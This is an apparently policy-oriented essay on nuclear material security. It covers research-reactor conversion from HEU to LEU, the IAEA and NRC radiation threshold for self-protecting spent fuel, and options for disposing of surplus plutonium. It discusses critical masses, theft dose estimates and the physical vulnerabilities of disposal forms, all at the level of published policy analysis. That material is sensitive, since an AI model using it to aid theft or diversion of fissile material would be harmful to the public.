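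Kazakhstan's IGR reactor is at a much earlier stage. It produces short, intense bursts of neutrons, and its uranium is spread through graphite blocks, so denser plates would not help. *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026), published by the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, describes a meeting with American officials and Argonne specialists from 26 to 30 January 2026. The Kazakh team showed experimental fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks containing LEU. The participants also visited the Ulba Metallurgical Plant to discuss making the fuel on an industrial scale. They agreed to study how far the fuel could deviate from its specification before the reactor behaved differently. The centre did not publish a conversion date or the quantity of HEU involved.

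Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor closed in 1991, so it needed no new fuel, but some of its uranium stayed in the country for another 35 years. The United States removed 54 used fuel assemblies of American origin in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). Fuel supplied by Britain remained. The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) lists 20 British assemblies, two American fuel plates and six smaller American pieces in the final shipment.

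That shipment was quick once the governments were cooperating. The American energy secretary visited Venezuela in February 2026, and a team from the Savannah River Site inspected the reactor in March to find out what equipment they would need. Less than six weeks after the first site visit, the crew had removed 13.5 kg of uranium (NNSA, 2026). They took it in a cask 100 miles by road to a port, where a British ship collected it. It reached the United States in early May and went to Savannah River, where H-Canyon will turn it into HALEU.

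The operation did little to reduce the risk of theft directly, although the NNSA called it a historic milestone. The uranium was enriched to just above 20 per cent, and 13.5 kg is less than 2 per cent of a bare critical mass at that enrichment. It contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA table would put in Category II if the fuel were fresh. At just under 20 per cent, practically the same material would be in Category III. A better argument for the removal is that it left no enriched uranium in the country, so nobody has to guard any there or worry about who will control it next.

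According to the same NNSA announcement, the agency and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium since 1996, an average of about 245 kg a year. The target for the 2027 budget year is 15 kg, which suggests that most of the easily removed material is gone.

Japan also sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of HALEU in May 2026, the largest single international uranium shipment in the NNSA's history. It came from the Fast Critical Assembly, a closed research facility, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (2026). The Y-12 plant in Tennessee will prepare the uranium for American reactor developers. The shipment does not officially count as an HEU removal because the material was already enriched to less than 20 per cent. Under Lyman's proposal, it would matter much more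 than the Venezuelan shipment. If the uranium was enriched to 19.75 per cent, it contained about 336 kg of uranium-235, nearly 17 times his Category I threshold.

### Why the most powerful reactors still use HEU

The reactors in the United States and western Europe that have not yet converted are mostly those that need the highest flux. Six are American: the reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, and the Advanced Test Reactor and its low-power companion in Idaho. Idaho also has TREAT, a graphite reactor that cannot convert until its own LEU fuel is ready. The European ones are BR2, FRM II and the reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble.

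In 2009 the NNSA expected to finish its worldwide conversion programme by 2018, but by 2016 the expected date had slipped to 2035. The National Academies attribute part of the delay to a longer list of reactors, and the rest to unexpected failures in tests of the monolithic alloy fuel and trouble manufacturing it. However, Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues (2017) say in *U.S. High Performance Research Reactor Conversion Program* that the programme selected this fuel because it had behaved well under irradiation. The accounts probably refer to different tests, since samples can do well in some conditions and fail in others. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* that preliminary designs for fuel elements with the alloy were complete by 2024.

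People disagree about how much of the delay was avoidable. Peter Hanlon, an NNSA official, told Physics Today in 2016 that more money would not shorten the time needed to make and irradiate test fuel. Alan Kuperman replied that past mismanagement was partly to blame, because DOE had spent years on fuels that turned out to be impossible to manufacture. Both can be right, because an irradiation test cannot be hurried, but it may be wasted if the fuel is chosen before anyone checks that a factory can make it.

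### The operators' objections

Operators mainly object that LEU could make their reactors perform worse. A BR2 engineer quoted by Nuclear Engineering International compared conversion to filling a car's tank with 20 per cent petrol and still expecting it to go as far and as fast as on a full tank. The comparison leaves out the solution, which is to put far more uranium in the fuel. For the FRM II reactor in Munich, independently checked calculations from 2022 indicated that monolithic fuel would make conversion possible. Bavaria's science minister has said he wants the reactor to keep the same scientific performance, according to MLZ, the research centre that uses its neutrons. No high-performance reactor has yet run on a full LEU core, so the evidence still consists of calculations and fuel tests.

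Converting BR2 could also interrupt the supply of medical isotopes. The reactor makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to scan the heart and find cancer, and a long interruption would affect patients in many countries. The Department of Energy reports that all the major producers of molybdenum-99 have given up HEU, but it must mean the uranium targets they place in a reactor to make the isotope, because BR2 is one of those producers and still uses HEU fuel. The conversion of the targets shows that the isotope can be made without HEU, but changing the reactor's fuel still carries a risk of interrupting production.

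In 2016 the National Academies recommended that the six American reactors use 45 per cent enriched fuel until LEU fuel was ready. They concluded that all six could run on a silicide fuel of that enrichment without losing performance. Kuperman opposed the idea because he expected operators to resist a second conversion. He also feared that 45 per cent enrichment would become acceptable for new reactors and remove the pressure on the navy to develop LEU fuel.

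The interim fuel, at 45 per cent enrichment, would have had a figure of merit of roughly 1.6, halfway between the scores for 93 and 20 per cent. This assumes that critical mass follows the trend in Bathke's data, which would put it at about 185 kg. The fuel would still have been HEU, and a rule against all civilian HEU is easier to defend than one with an exception. Even so, the Academies' recommendation looks better now than in 2016, because the American reactors have spent another ten years on weapons-grade fuel. Kuperman's warning about new reactors would still apply, but a firm deadline for the final conversion could have reduced that danger.

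The Academies also considered closing ageing reactors or accepting lower performance, as long as new neutron sources using LEU could do the necessary work. This would avoid designing a special fuel for a reactor near the end of its life. But the replacement would need funding, and users would be worse off if the old reactor closed before the new one opened.

### The current schedule

The American conversions were supposed to start in 2026, with Missouri first. In June 2026 the NRC and the NNSA were still discussing how to qualify and manufacture the fuel for Missouri, MIT and NIST, according to the agenda of the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). The 2027 budget request sets no new completion date. It would cut the budget line for conversion and uranium supply from $143 million to $118 million. This is partly because the 2026 budget included extra money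 for the high-performance reactors, and the programme will keep spending that money through 2027.

| Reactor | Date given in 2016 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | First American conversion, from 2026 | Fuel qualification still in preparation in June 2026 |
| MIT and NIST | Between 2026 and 2032 | As for Missouri |
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | Between 2026 and 2032 | No new official date |
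| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Oak Ridge | 2032, the last American conversion | No new official date |
| BR2, Belgium | By 2035 | Approval sought in 2027, conversion soon afterwards |
| Institut Laue-Langevin, France | By 2035 | Waiting for a new high-density fuel |
| FRM II, Germany | Outside the American schedule | Test assembly to be irradiated in 2028 |

The Belgian reactor BR2 is the closest to converting. It still runs on American uranium enriched to 93 per cent, and the United States approved the most recent export licence in May 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026). The reactor's operator, SCK CEN, had aimed to convert it in 2026, according to SCK CEN's *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel*. It has now submitted its safety case and hopes for approval in 2027. Framatome has a contract to supply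 the fuel, so the remaining delay depends mainly on the Belgian regulator.

FRM II is further from converting, although its 2003 operating licence required it to. Framatome announced in November 2026 that it had made the first two full-size plates, using depleted uranium to prove the manufacturing process. The next step is a test assembly containing HALEU, due to be irradiated in 2028. The developers must then examine the fuel and satisfy the regulator, so the reactor is unlikely to run regularly on LEU before the 2030s.

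## Using radiation to protect material from theft

Fuel that has been used in a reactor gives off enough radiation to injure or kill anyone who handles it without shielding. Specialists call this self-protection, and regulators may require less security for HEU that has spent enough time in a reactor than for fresh HEU. Since at least the early 1980s, critics have disputed how much self-protection should reduce security requirements, mainly because the official radiation threshold is too low to stop a determined thief in the act.

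### Where the radiation comes from

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. In the reactor, each atom that splits leaves two lighter atoms, called fission products, most of which are unstable and emit radiation as they decay. Some of this radiation is electrons, which the fuel and its metal casing largely stop. The danger to someone standing nearby comes from gamma rays, which can pass through metal and the human body. Operators therefore keep used fuel under several metres of water or in thick-walled casks.

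Fission products decay at very different rates. Those with half-lives of seconds to weeks emit most of the radiation at first but soon decay away. After a few years, much of the gamma radiation comes from caesium-134, with a half-life of two years, and caesium-137, with a half-life of about 30 years. After a decade or two, caesium-137 accounts for nearly all of it.

The radiation may frighten a thief off, force him to work slowly behind shielding, or make him too ill to finish. These effects require very different doses. A dose that does little lasting harm may be enough to frighten him, but making him collapse within minutes takes several times a fatal dose, because radiation sickness usually takes hours to weeks to develop.

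### Doses and their effects

The unit of absorbed dose is the gray, which is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue and equals 100 rad. Many of the American studies use the rem, which also accounts for how harmful each type of radiation is. For gamma rays, 100 rem corresponds to about 1 gray, so all the figures below are in grays.

The table gives the textbook effects of a radiation dose received by the whole body over a short time, without medical treatment. The other columns show how long a person would have to stand one metre from the source to receive that dose.

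| Dose | Typical effect | At 1 gray per hour | At 10 grays per hour | At 100 grays per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gray | Nausea in some people; nearly everyone survives | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 4 grays | About half die within two months | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 grays | Practically everyone dies, usually within weeks | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 20 grays | Disabling within a short time; certain death | 20 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes |

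Someone who touches the fuel receives a higher dose rate than someone standing one metre away. Even so, a field of 1 gray per hour would take hours to deliver a dose that often kills, and the victim might not die for weeks.

### The threshold of 1 gray per hour

Under a rule the IAEA introduced in 1975, fuel that was in Category I or II before irradiation may drop one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre, unshielded. The IAEA's current recommendations keep that figure. A store with 10 kg of uranium-235 in used HEU fuel can therefore be Category II, although the same fuel would be Category I if fresh.

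The main American rule for Category II and III material at civilian sites uses the same threshold to grant a full exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection*, in the version current on 16 July 2026, exempts material above 1 gray per hour from all the section's requirements, provided it is not readily separable from the radioactive material around it. Used fuel is still protected, because power reactors and spent-fuel stores have their own security rules. *Irradiated Reactor Fuel*, a definition from the Department of Energy's directives, applies the same dose rate at 3 feet, slightly less than a metre, and adds a minimum weight of 100 grams and a minimum radioactivity of 20,000 curies.

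The threshold has mattered most for American research reactors with more than 5 kg of HEU, a Category I quantity. In 1979 the NRC tightened the rules for Category I sites but temporarily exempted these reactors, fearing that most would close if they had to comply. It gave them Category II rules and some extra measures against theft by insiders. A reactor could avoid even the extra measures if less than 5 kg of its HEU was fresh or below the radiation threshold. Lyman and Kuperman's 2002 conference paper, *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel*, calls this a loophole that let reactors keep well over a bomb's worth of HEU under minimal security. The temporary exemption was still in force when the paper appeared, 23 years after the NRC granted it.

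### Why critics think it is too low

A Los Alamos study from the early 1980s reported that the threshold had apparently come from the idea that thieves would receive too large a dose to finish the job. But according to Lyman and Kuperman, the study estimated that stealing 5 kg of HEU in used fuel that just met the threshold would expose a thief to a total of only 0.5 to 1 gray. Most people could keep working after such a dose, and nearly all would survive it. Their risk of dying of cancer would rise by a few percentage points, based on the usual estimate of about 5 per cent per gray. Many people accept a risk like this for money or a cause, so the critics' case does not depend on attackers being suicidal. To disable thieves before they finished, the fuel would need to deliver a dose of roughly 100 grays per hour.

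Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, said in 1982 that the threshold was "a meaningless number without technical justification". The NRC's staff disagreed. *Physical Protection Requirements for Nonpower Reactor (NPR) Licensees Possessing Formula Quantities* (Dircks, 1982), a proposal from the NRC's executive director for operations, would have kept the threshold at 1 gray per hour but made it easier to meet. Operators could average the dose rate over all their used fuel, as long as no single element fell below half the threshold. The staff defended averaging by arguing that very few insiders would know how radioactive a particular element was. Operators had complained that they might have to run their reactors just to keep the fuel radioactive enough. Under the proposal, an operator whose fuel fell below the threshold would have 90 days before full Category I measures applied.

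The same proposal contained a better test, based on the total dose a thief could expect while stealing 5 kg of HEU. Unlike dose rate, total dose reflects how long the theft takes. If it was at least 20 grays, which the staff considered quickly disabling and certainly fatal, Category III security would be enough. But the staff used this test only to relax security further, since fuel that failed it could still qualify for Category II by meeting the old threshold. They expected that at most three of the 15 reactors concerned, and possibly none, would have to adopt the full Category I measures.

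This scheme did not replace the interim rules. In 1984 the NRC announced that it would re-examine the technical basis of the threshold, but it had not finished by 2002. It also did not adopt a staff recommendation that operators prepare a Category I plan in case their fuel lost its self-protection. Lyman and Kuperman say that the decision to convert most of the reactors to LEU overtook these efforts. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered extra security at research reactors above 2 megawatts but kept the details secret.

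Later studies also favoured higher levels. *Improving RR Security* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2009) describes a 2005 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that counted fuel as self-protecting only if a thief would collapse before completing the theft. The study assumed that the theft takes ten minutes, that a person collapses after 25 grays, and that people work less efficiently as the dose builds up. It too arrived at about 100 grays per hour. At that rate a person would receive 25 grays in 15 minutes, so the thief fails only if the radiation slows him enough that ten minutes' work takes more than 15. The figure depends heavily on these assumptions, but no plausible change to them would bring it down to 1 gray per hour.

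Bathke's team chose a level between the two, 5 grays per hour. In *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the team explains that it raised the self-protecting dose rate in its figure of merit to this level from the traditional 1 gray per hour after a technical review. A dose rate of 1 gray per hour barely lowers the score. HEU enriched to 93 per cent scores 2.19 with negligible radiation, 2.16 if the stolen item gives off 1 gray per hour, and 0.96 at 5 grays per hour, which is just inside the "unattractive" band. Because the team built the threshold of 5 into the figure of merit, the lower score is not separate evidence for that threshold.

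The official rules still use 1 gray per hour, probably in part because of the cost of changing them. Lyman and Kuperman expected that raising the threshold to a disabling level would force nearly all the American research reactors still using HEU to upgrade to Category I security. They suggested that the government pay for the upgrades in return for a firm commitment to convert from HEU. They also noted that even power-reactor fuel does not stay at a disabling level for long after it leaves the reactor, so a threshold of 100 grays per hour would practically abolish the exemption for used fuel. That may be the right policy for HEU, but a regulator who wanted it could remove the exemption directly.

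### How long the protection lasts

Once caesium-137 dominates, the dose rate halves about every 30 years. The time it takes to fall from an initial value D₀ to a lower value D₁ is:

t = 30 years × log₂(D₀ / D₁)

For a fall from 10 grays per hour to 1, the ratio is 10 and its base-2 logarithm is 3.32, so the fall takes about 100 years. The table applies the same formula to other starting values.

| Dose rate now, at one metre | Years until it falls to 5 grays per hour | Years until it falls to 1 gray per hour |
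|---|---|---|
| 20 grays per hour | 60 | 130 |
| 10 grays per hour | 30 | 100 |
| 5 grays per hour | 0 | 70 |
| 2 grays per hour | Already below | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 grays per hour would therefore end the concession about 70 years earlier for fuel whose radiation comes mainly from caesium-137.

Used power-reactor fuel typically gives off about 10 grays per hour a few decades after leaving the reactor, so it can stay above the official threshold for more than a century. Exceeding the threshold does not rule out theft, however. *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air* warns that a small group working in secret could obtain plutonium from fuel that had cooled for several years, if its members would accept substantial but not lethal doses. The warning does not establish how likely such a group would be to succeed.

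Research-reactor fuel can lose its protection much sooner. In an example from Argonne National Laboratory, a fuel assembly started with 280 grams of uranium-235, ran at an average of 25 kilowatts and used up 40 per cent of its uranium-235, or 112 grams. Three years after it left the reactor, its dose rate at one metre was 0.0102 grays per hour for each gram used up, or 1.14 grays per hour in total, just above the threshold. The assembly stayed self-protecting for only four years after leaving the reactor.

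The formula for caesium-137 would have given nearly six more years, which is too long because other fission products still supplied part of the radiation after three years and were decaying faster. The low starting level of radiation matters even more. A power-reactor assembly contains nearly half a tonne of uranium and releases roughly 200 times as much energy as the assembly in Argonne's example, so it builds up about 200 times as many fission products. The dose rate outside rises by a smaller factor because the uranium in a large assembly absorbs much of the radiation from its interior.

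The design of the research reactor makes little difference to the dose rate. Argonne found that two other common types of fuel assembly gave dose rates only 4 to 5 per cent higher under the same conditions. The dose rate depends mainly on how much uranium the reactor has used up, how fast it did so and how long ago. *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection* (Pond and Matos, 1996) gives a method for using these quantities to estimate how long a given assembly would stay above the threshold. Owners usually have to calculate this, and different computer codes can give different results. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2023) published the work of a task force that had been comparing the codes' predictions for bare used assemblies since 2015.

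Fuel from a more powerful research reactor starts out much more radioactive, but its dose rate falls quickly. For typical flat-plate fuel, Dalnoki-Veress calculated that the dose rate stays above 10 grays per hour for less than five months. He therefore suggested removing used HEU fuel from the site about five months after it leaves the core, or sooner if possible. This would help prevent theft, but operators normally let fuel cool for longer, which makes it easier to transport and exposes the people moving it to less radiation.

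Used fuel can require more security as its radiation decays. Suppose a closed reactor has 8 kg of uranium-235 left in used HEU fuel. While the fuel gives off more than 1 gray per hour, the IAEA rule allows it to be protected as Category II. When the dose rate falls below that, the same fuel belongs in Category I, and the owner has to pay for more guards at a site that no longer does useful work. Converting the reactor earlier would have avoided this problem, because its last fuel would have been LEU.

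### What radiation is worth against different thieves

The National Academies describe fission products as the main barrier to processing used fuel for weapons, but this barrier hinders states least. A state with a reprocessing plant already has shielded rooms, remote-controlled equipment and trained staff, and it can wait for the fuel's radioactivity to fall. Radiation may make a hurried or secret effort harder, but inspectors must rely mainly on accounting and surveillance to detect such an effort.

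People willing to die are harder to deter than the thieves regulators had in mind in the 1970s. Lyman and Kuperman quote an NRC document from that period in which the agency doubted that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, partly because it thought they were averse to risking very large numbers of lives. That was no longer a safe assumption after September 2001. The Los Alamos estimate shows that at 1 gray per hour, a thief would not need to be willing to die.

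Radiation makes theft harder even for people who do not fear it. Shielding for a power-reactor assembly weighs many tonnes, so moving the assembly safely takes a crane and a heavy vehicle. Thieves who go without shielding have to work quickly and may become ill before they can do anything with the material. Gamma rays also make stolen used fuel much easier to detect than fresh HEU. A thief who escapes with the fuel still has to separate the uranium or plutonium from it while protecting himself from the radiation. Dircks argued that this would take "a large commitment of resources". He added that a research-reactor fuel element usually held only 100 to 200 grams of uranium-235, so a thief would have to take dozens of them, which would give guards more time to respond.

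It is reasonable to count radiation as a source of delay, but delay is useful only if someone notices the theft and can intervene. *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, a National Academies panel report from 2000, treats the plutonium in typical used power-reactor fuel as a benchmark for disposing of weapons plutonium, but says that this fuel is not adequately "self protecting" without vaults, alarms and guards.

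The case for a lower category is also much stronger for power-reactor fuel than for used HEU fuel. A power-reactor assembly is heavy, its uranium cannot be used directly in a weapon, and only 1 to 2 per cent of it is plutonium. Research-reactor elements are smaller, often less radioactive, and may still contain uranium enriched to well above 20 per cent. The National Research Council's *Spent DOE Nuclear Fuel* (2003) concludes that used HEU fuel needs more rigorous protection and accounting than commercial fuel because it is less resistant to theft. A single threshold of 1 gray per hour does not account for an item's weight or for how useful its contents would be once the radiation was no longer an obstacle.

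For power-reactor fuel, the problem will grow as stores age. The Academies panel advised strengthening the other barriers over time, as the radiation weakens and more countries learn to reprocess fuel, and eventually putting the material in a monitored underground repository. The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would also let stand-alone spent-fuel stores outside a reactor's guarded area adopt security programmes suited to their risk. This could save money at sites where cooling of the fuel has reduced the danger of sabotage. But cooled fuel is also less dangerous to a thief, so a security programme based only on the danger to the public could become weaker as the risk of theft grows.

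## Making surplus plutonium as hard to use as spent fuel

When the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia each expected to have 50 tonnes or more of plutonium left over from dismantled weapons. They could dilute surplus uranium and sell it as fuel, but there is no equivalent diluent for plutonium. American scientists proposed making the surplus plutonium about as hard to use in a weapon as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian power reactors. Thirty years later, the United States has disposed of only a small part of its surplus, and in 2026 it began negotiating to let private companies have nearly 20 tonnes.

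### Why no isotope will dilute plutonium

Downblending uranium works because uranium-238 is abundant and can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. Plutonium is almost entirely man-made, so any isotope used to dilute it would have to come from a reactor, and every plutonium isotope that reactors make in quantity can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In Bathke's figures, the bare critical mass rises only from 10.5 kg for weapons-grade plutonium to 14.4 kg for reactor-grade, whereas diluting uranium from 93 to 20 per cent uranium-235 raises it fifteenfold. Adding plutonium-238 would make the material hotter rather than increase its critical mass, and nobody has enough of that isotope to do it.

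An owner can still mix plutonium with other elements, but a thief or a state can separate it out again chemically. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) calls this separation "straightforward" for plutonium in fresh reactor fuel.

Power companies paid for the LEU made from Russian weapons uranium, but plutonium fuel cost more than ordinary uranium fuel even if the plutonium was free, because factories have to protect their workers from a highly toxic material and guard it heavily. Any method of disposing of plutonium would therefore need a subsidy.

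### The standard of 1994

The Academy's study began in 1992, when Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, asked what to do with the surplus. Matthew Bunn, who later built the model of nuclear terrorism risk, directed the study. The committee feared that someone might steal the plutonium, or that its owners might put it back into weapons. It also thought that other countries might lose faith in disarmament if the two largest nuclear powers kept tonnes of plutonium ready for use.

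The committee rejected both storing the plutonium indefinitely and eliminating it completely. Storage would cost little for several decades but leave the plutonium directly usable. Elimination, such as by sending it into space or recycling it repeatedly through reactors, would add cost and delay for little gain. Civilian reactors were adding 60 to 70 tonnes of plutonium to the world's stock every year, more than the entire American surplus, and nearly all of it was inside spent fuel.

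The committee instead proposed the spent fuel standard, under which weapons plutonium should become "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. Weapons plutonium that was easier to use than this would remain a special danger, but making it much harder to use would be wasted effort unless governments did the same with all civilian plutonium. The benchmark was fuel 20 to 30 years old, because spent fuel becomes easier to handle with age.

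Meeting the standard would delay a capable state only briefly. IAEA advisers estimated that turning the plutonium in spent fuel into a weapon would take one to three months, compared with seven to ten days for plutonium metal. The delay would matter more to a sub-state group, which would first have to steal the fuel and then build and hide a processing plant.

The committee also said that the plutonium's owner should guard and account for it as strictly as for intact weapons during transport and processing, from warhead to final form. It wanted as few transport steps and sites as possible, and it advised against any method that did not reduce the total risk compared with leaving the plutonium in storage.

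### Burning it or burying it with waste

The committee's two favoured methods both combine plutonium with fission products. In the first, a factory mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, and an ordinary power reactor burns it once. This consumes 20 to 80 per cent of the plutonium, depending on the reactor and fuel, so a country that started with 50 tonnes would still have 10 to 40 tonnes. The committee accepted this because the main purpose was to leave the remaining plutonium inside intensely radioactive spent fuel. The isotopic mix would also move towards reactor-grade, though that alone would not prevent its use in a weapon.

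The second method is immobilisation, which locks plutonium into a solid together with radioactive waste. The original idea was to dissolve the plutonium in the molten glass that the Savannah River Site was preparing to make from its waste. DOE found that glass able to hold enough plutonium would have to be melted at temperatures at which caesium, the main source of radiation, evaporates, so it switched to a design called can-in-canister. Workers would put the plutonium into small ceramic discs, seal the discs in steel cans and fix the cans in a rack inside a large canister. They would then fill the space around the cans with glass containing the waste. Disposing of 50 tonnes of plutonium this way would take about 1,700 canisters.

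In 2000 another Academy panel compared these products with typical spent fuel. It also considered burning MOX in CANDU reactors, Canadian reactors that use much smaller fuel bundles. A variant called CANFLEX would leave the fuel in the reactor longer and lock 40 used bundles into one welded rack. The table gives physical data from the National Academy of Sciences' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*, with dose rates converted to grays. The typical spent fuel is 30 years old, and the panel assessed the products at about ten years.

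| Item | Mass (kg) | Plutonium share by weight | Dose rate at one metre (grays per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spent fuel assembly | 250 to 670 | about 1% | 5 to 8 |
| Spent MOX assembly, ordinary reactor | 250 to 670 | 2 to 3% | 10 to 15 |
| Spent MOX bundle, standard CANDU | 24 | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| CANFLEX rack of 40 bundles | about 1,000 | 1.8% | 7 |
| Can-in-canister | about 2,500 | about 1% | 5 |

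### The panel's verdicts

The National Academies panel rated each product on eleven barriers to acquiring the plutonium, separating it and using it. It counted only intrinsic properties, meaning those of the smallest item that someone could realistically remove whole from a store, repository or vehicle. It excluded guards, vaults and alarms because, it argued, a bare weapon core would otherwise meet the standard as long as its vault was strong enough.

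In the next table, "same" means a barrier is comparable to that of typical spent fuel, and "worse" means it is lower. The second column shows how important the panel considered each barrier against theft by a sub-state group.

| Barrier | Importance | MOX, ordinary reactor | MOX, standard CANDU | CANFLEX | Can-in-canister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and bulk | Moderate | Same | Much worse | Same | Better |
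| Dilution of the plutonium | High | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
| Radiation hazard to thieves | Moderate | Same | Worse | Same | Same, given enough caesium |
| Difficulty of stripping the item down on site | High | Same | Same | Worse | Same to much worse |
| Signs that reveal a theft | Moderate to high | Better | Worse | Same | Same |
| Difficulty of taking the item apart later | Moderate | Same | Same | Same | Better |
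| Difficulty of the chemistry | High | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Quantity to process | High | Worse | Same | Worse | Worse |
| Hazards to the people processing it | Moderate | Better | Worse | Same | Same |
| Signs that reveal processing | High | Same | Same | Same | Worse, but improvable |
| Isotopic mix | Low | Same | Same | Better | Much worse |
| **Verdict** | | **Passes** | **Fails** | **Marginal** | **Depends on tests** |

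The standard CANDU bundle fails mainly because it is small and weakly radioactive. Its dose rate of 0.5 grays per hour would be below the official threshold for reduced security. But a thief would need nearly 100 bundles, compared with four to ten ordinary fuel assemblies, to get as much plutonium as one canister holds. The CANFLEX rack solves the size problem, but the panel worried that thieves might break it up.

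With the can-in-canister design, attackers might be able to remove the cans at the storage site and leave the radioactive glass behind. They would then have plutonium that was fairly portable and only weakly radioactive. A team at Sandia National Laboratories, asked to think like attackers, argued that skilled people might do this quickly with an early version. The designers at Livermore replied that the newer version was much stronger, and that an attack violent enough to remove the glass would probably scatter the ceramic too. The panel thought physical tests were needed to settle the disagreement. It also wanted proof that Savannah River could supply the caesium, since the process meant to extract it from the waste had failed and a replacement was about ten years away.

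The verdicts involve a good deal of judgement. The panel gave equal weight to theft by a sub-state group, theft on behalf of another state and recovery by the owner. If theft by a sub-state group were the only concern, MOX would look somewhat weaker than in the overall verdict, because it does worse on two barriers of high importance and better only on two lesser ones. The can-in-canister would look better, because a group that would accept any nuclear yield has little reason to care that the plutonium stays weapons-grade. The can-in-canister's value against theft would depend mostly on the results of the tests that the panel wanted.

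Britain now plans to immobilise its own separated plutonium. Staff at a new plant at Sellafield, due to open in 2029, will repack more than 30,000 packages for storage. But according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test*, researchers are still looking for the best way to immobilise the plutonium.

### How much of the standard is radiation

Only two of the eleven barriers are direct radiation hazards, one to thieves and one to the people who later process the material. The second also includes the risk of an accidental chain reaction. The panel rated both as moderate against theft because even the strongest radiation from these items would not quickly disable thieves who took modest precautions. It gave more weight to dilution, the quantity of material to process, the difficulty of separation and the chance of detection.

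The panel declined to use a formula, but the ratings can be scored roughly by counting low as 1, moderate as 2, "moderate to high" as 2.5 and high as 3. Against a sub-state group, the eleven barriers then add up to 26.5. The two direct radiation hazards contribute 4, or 15 per cent. Adding the full value of the two detection barriers, which depend partly on radiation, brings the share to 36 per cent.

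These percentages probably understate the role of radiation, because radiation also makes other steps harder. While spent fuel is intensely radioactive, anyone extracting its plutonium has to work by remote control, which the 1994 committee called the largest single obstacle. If the material contained no fission products, they could do the same chemistry with little shielding and simpler equipment. Leaving out fission products therefore weakens more than two of the barriers in the table.

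### The mixed-oxide plant

In June 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for about 8,500 weapons at the 1994 committee's planning figure of 4 kg per weapon. According to *Background*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences panel's report, the United States was to turn 25.5 tonnes into MOX fuel and immobilise 8.5 tonnes, while Russia would turn all of its plutonium into MOX. The Academy had recommended that each country develop both methods, so that a failure of one would not stop the work.

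The United States soon gave up that insurance. The second Bush administration cancelled immobilisation in 2002 to save money, and a 2010 revision of the agreement committed the United States to turning all 34 tonnes into MOX. The fuel itself was feasible. In 2005 Duke Energy loaded four test assemblies, made in France from American weapons plutonium, into its Catawba reactor in South Carolina.

The problem was the cost of the factory. When construction began at Savannah River in 2007, DOE expected the building to cost just under $5 billion. By 2016 its estimate was about $17 billion, with completion decades away. In May 2018 the energy secretary, Rick Perry, told Congress that finishing the MOX programme would cost about $49 billion, compared with about $20 billion for diluting and burying the plutonium. DOE cancelled the construction contract that October. Critics put the money lost at about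 $7 billion in *Public Interest Groups Warn NNSA on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), a joint press release by Nuclear Watch New Mexico and two other groups. The NNSA is now converting the building into a factory for plutonium weapon cores.

### Dilution and burial

The replacement was called "dilute and dispose". Workers would mix plutonium oxide with other materials until it made up less than a tenth of the weight, then seal the mixture in drums. Trucks would take the drums to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, a repository about 650 metres underground in a salt bed that slowly closes around the waste. The programme was to cover about 40 tonnes of plutonium, including an earlier batch.

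This form clearly fails the spent fuel standard under the 2000 panel's rules. It can hold several times as much plutonium per kilogram as spent fuel, it contains no fission products, and its plutonium is still weapons-grade. A drum is also easier to move than a fuel assembly. The 1994 committee had already written that chemical barriers alone could not meet the standard.

Supporters of dilution can reply that the panel's rules leave out the main barrier, which is burial. The 1994 committee thought boreholes several kilometres deep might be as good as MOX or glass, because the physical barrier would replace the radiation. It also expected that repositories would have to protect spent fuel once its radioactivity had faded. After 200 years, the caesium in spent fuel gives off about a hundredth of its original radiation, so spent fuel and diluted plutonium would both depend mostly on the rock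 above them for protection.

The comparison with boreholes is imperfect, because a mined repository has shafts and tunnels and stays open for decades while workers fill it. But a sub-state group could hardly reopen a salt mine unnoticed, so once the mine is sealed, the plutonium's lack of radiation makes little practical difference to the risk of theft.

The period before burial is more worrying. Drums would wait in stores and travel by road without any radiation barrier, and a group that stole enough of them would only have to separate the plutonium chemically. Guards would have to compensate for the missing barrier. MOX has a similar weakness, because fresh fuel lacks the fission products that form in a reactor and make spent fuel highly radioactive. The MOX plant would also have handled pure plutonium for many years. If dilution is faster, it could reduce the total time the plutonium is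 exposed to theft, which was one of the 1994 committee's main concerns.

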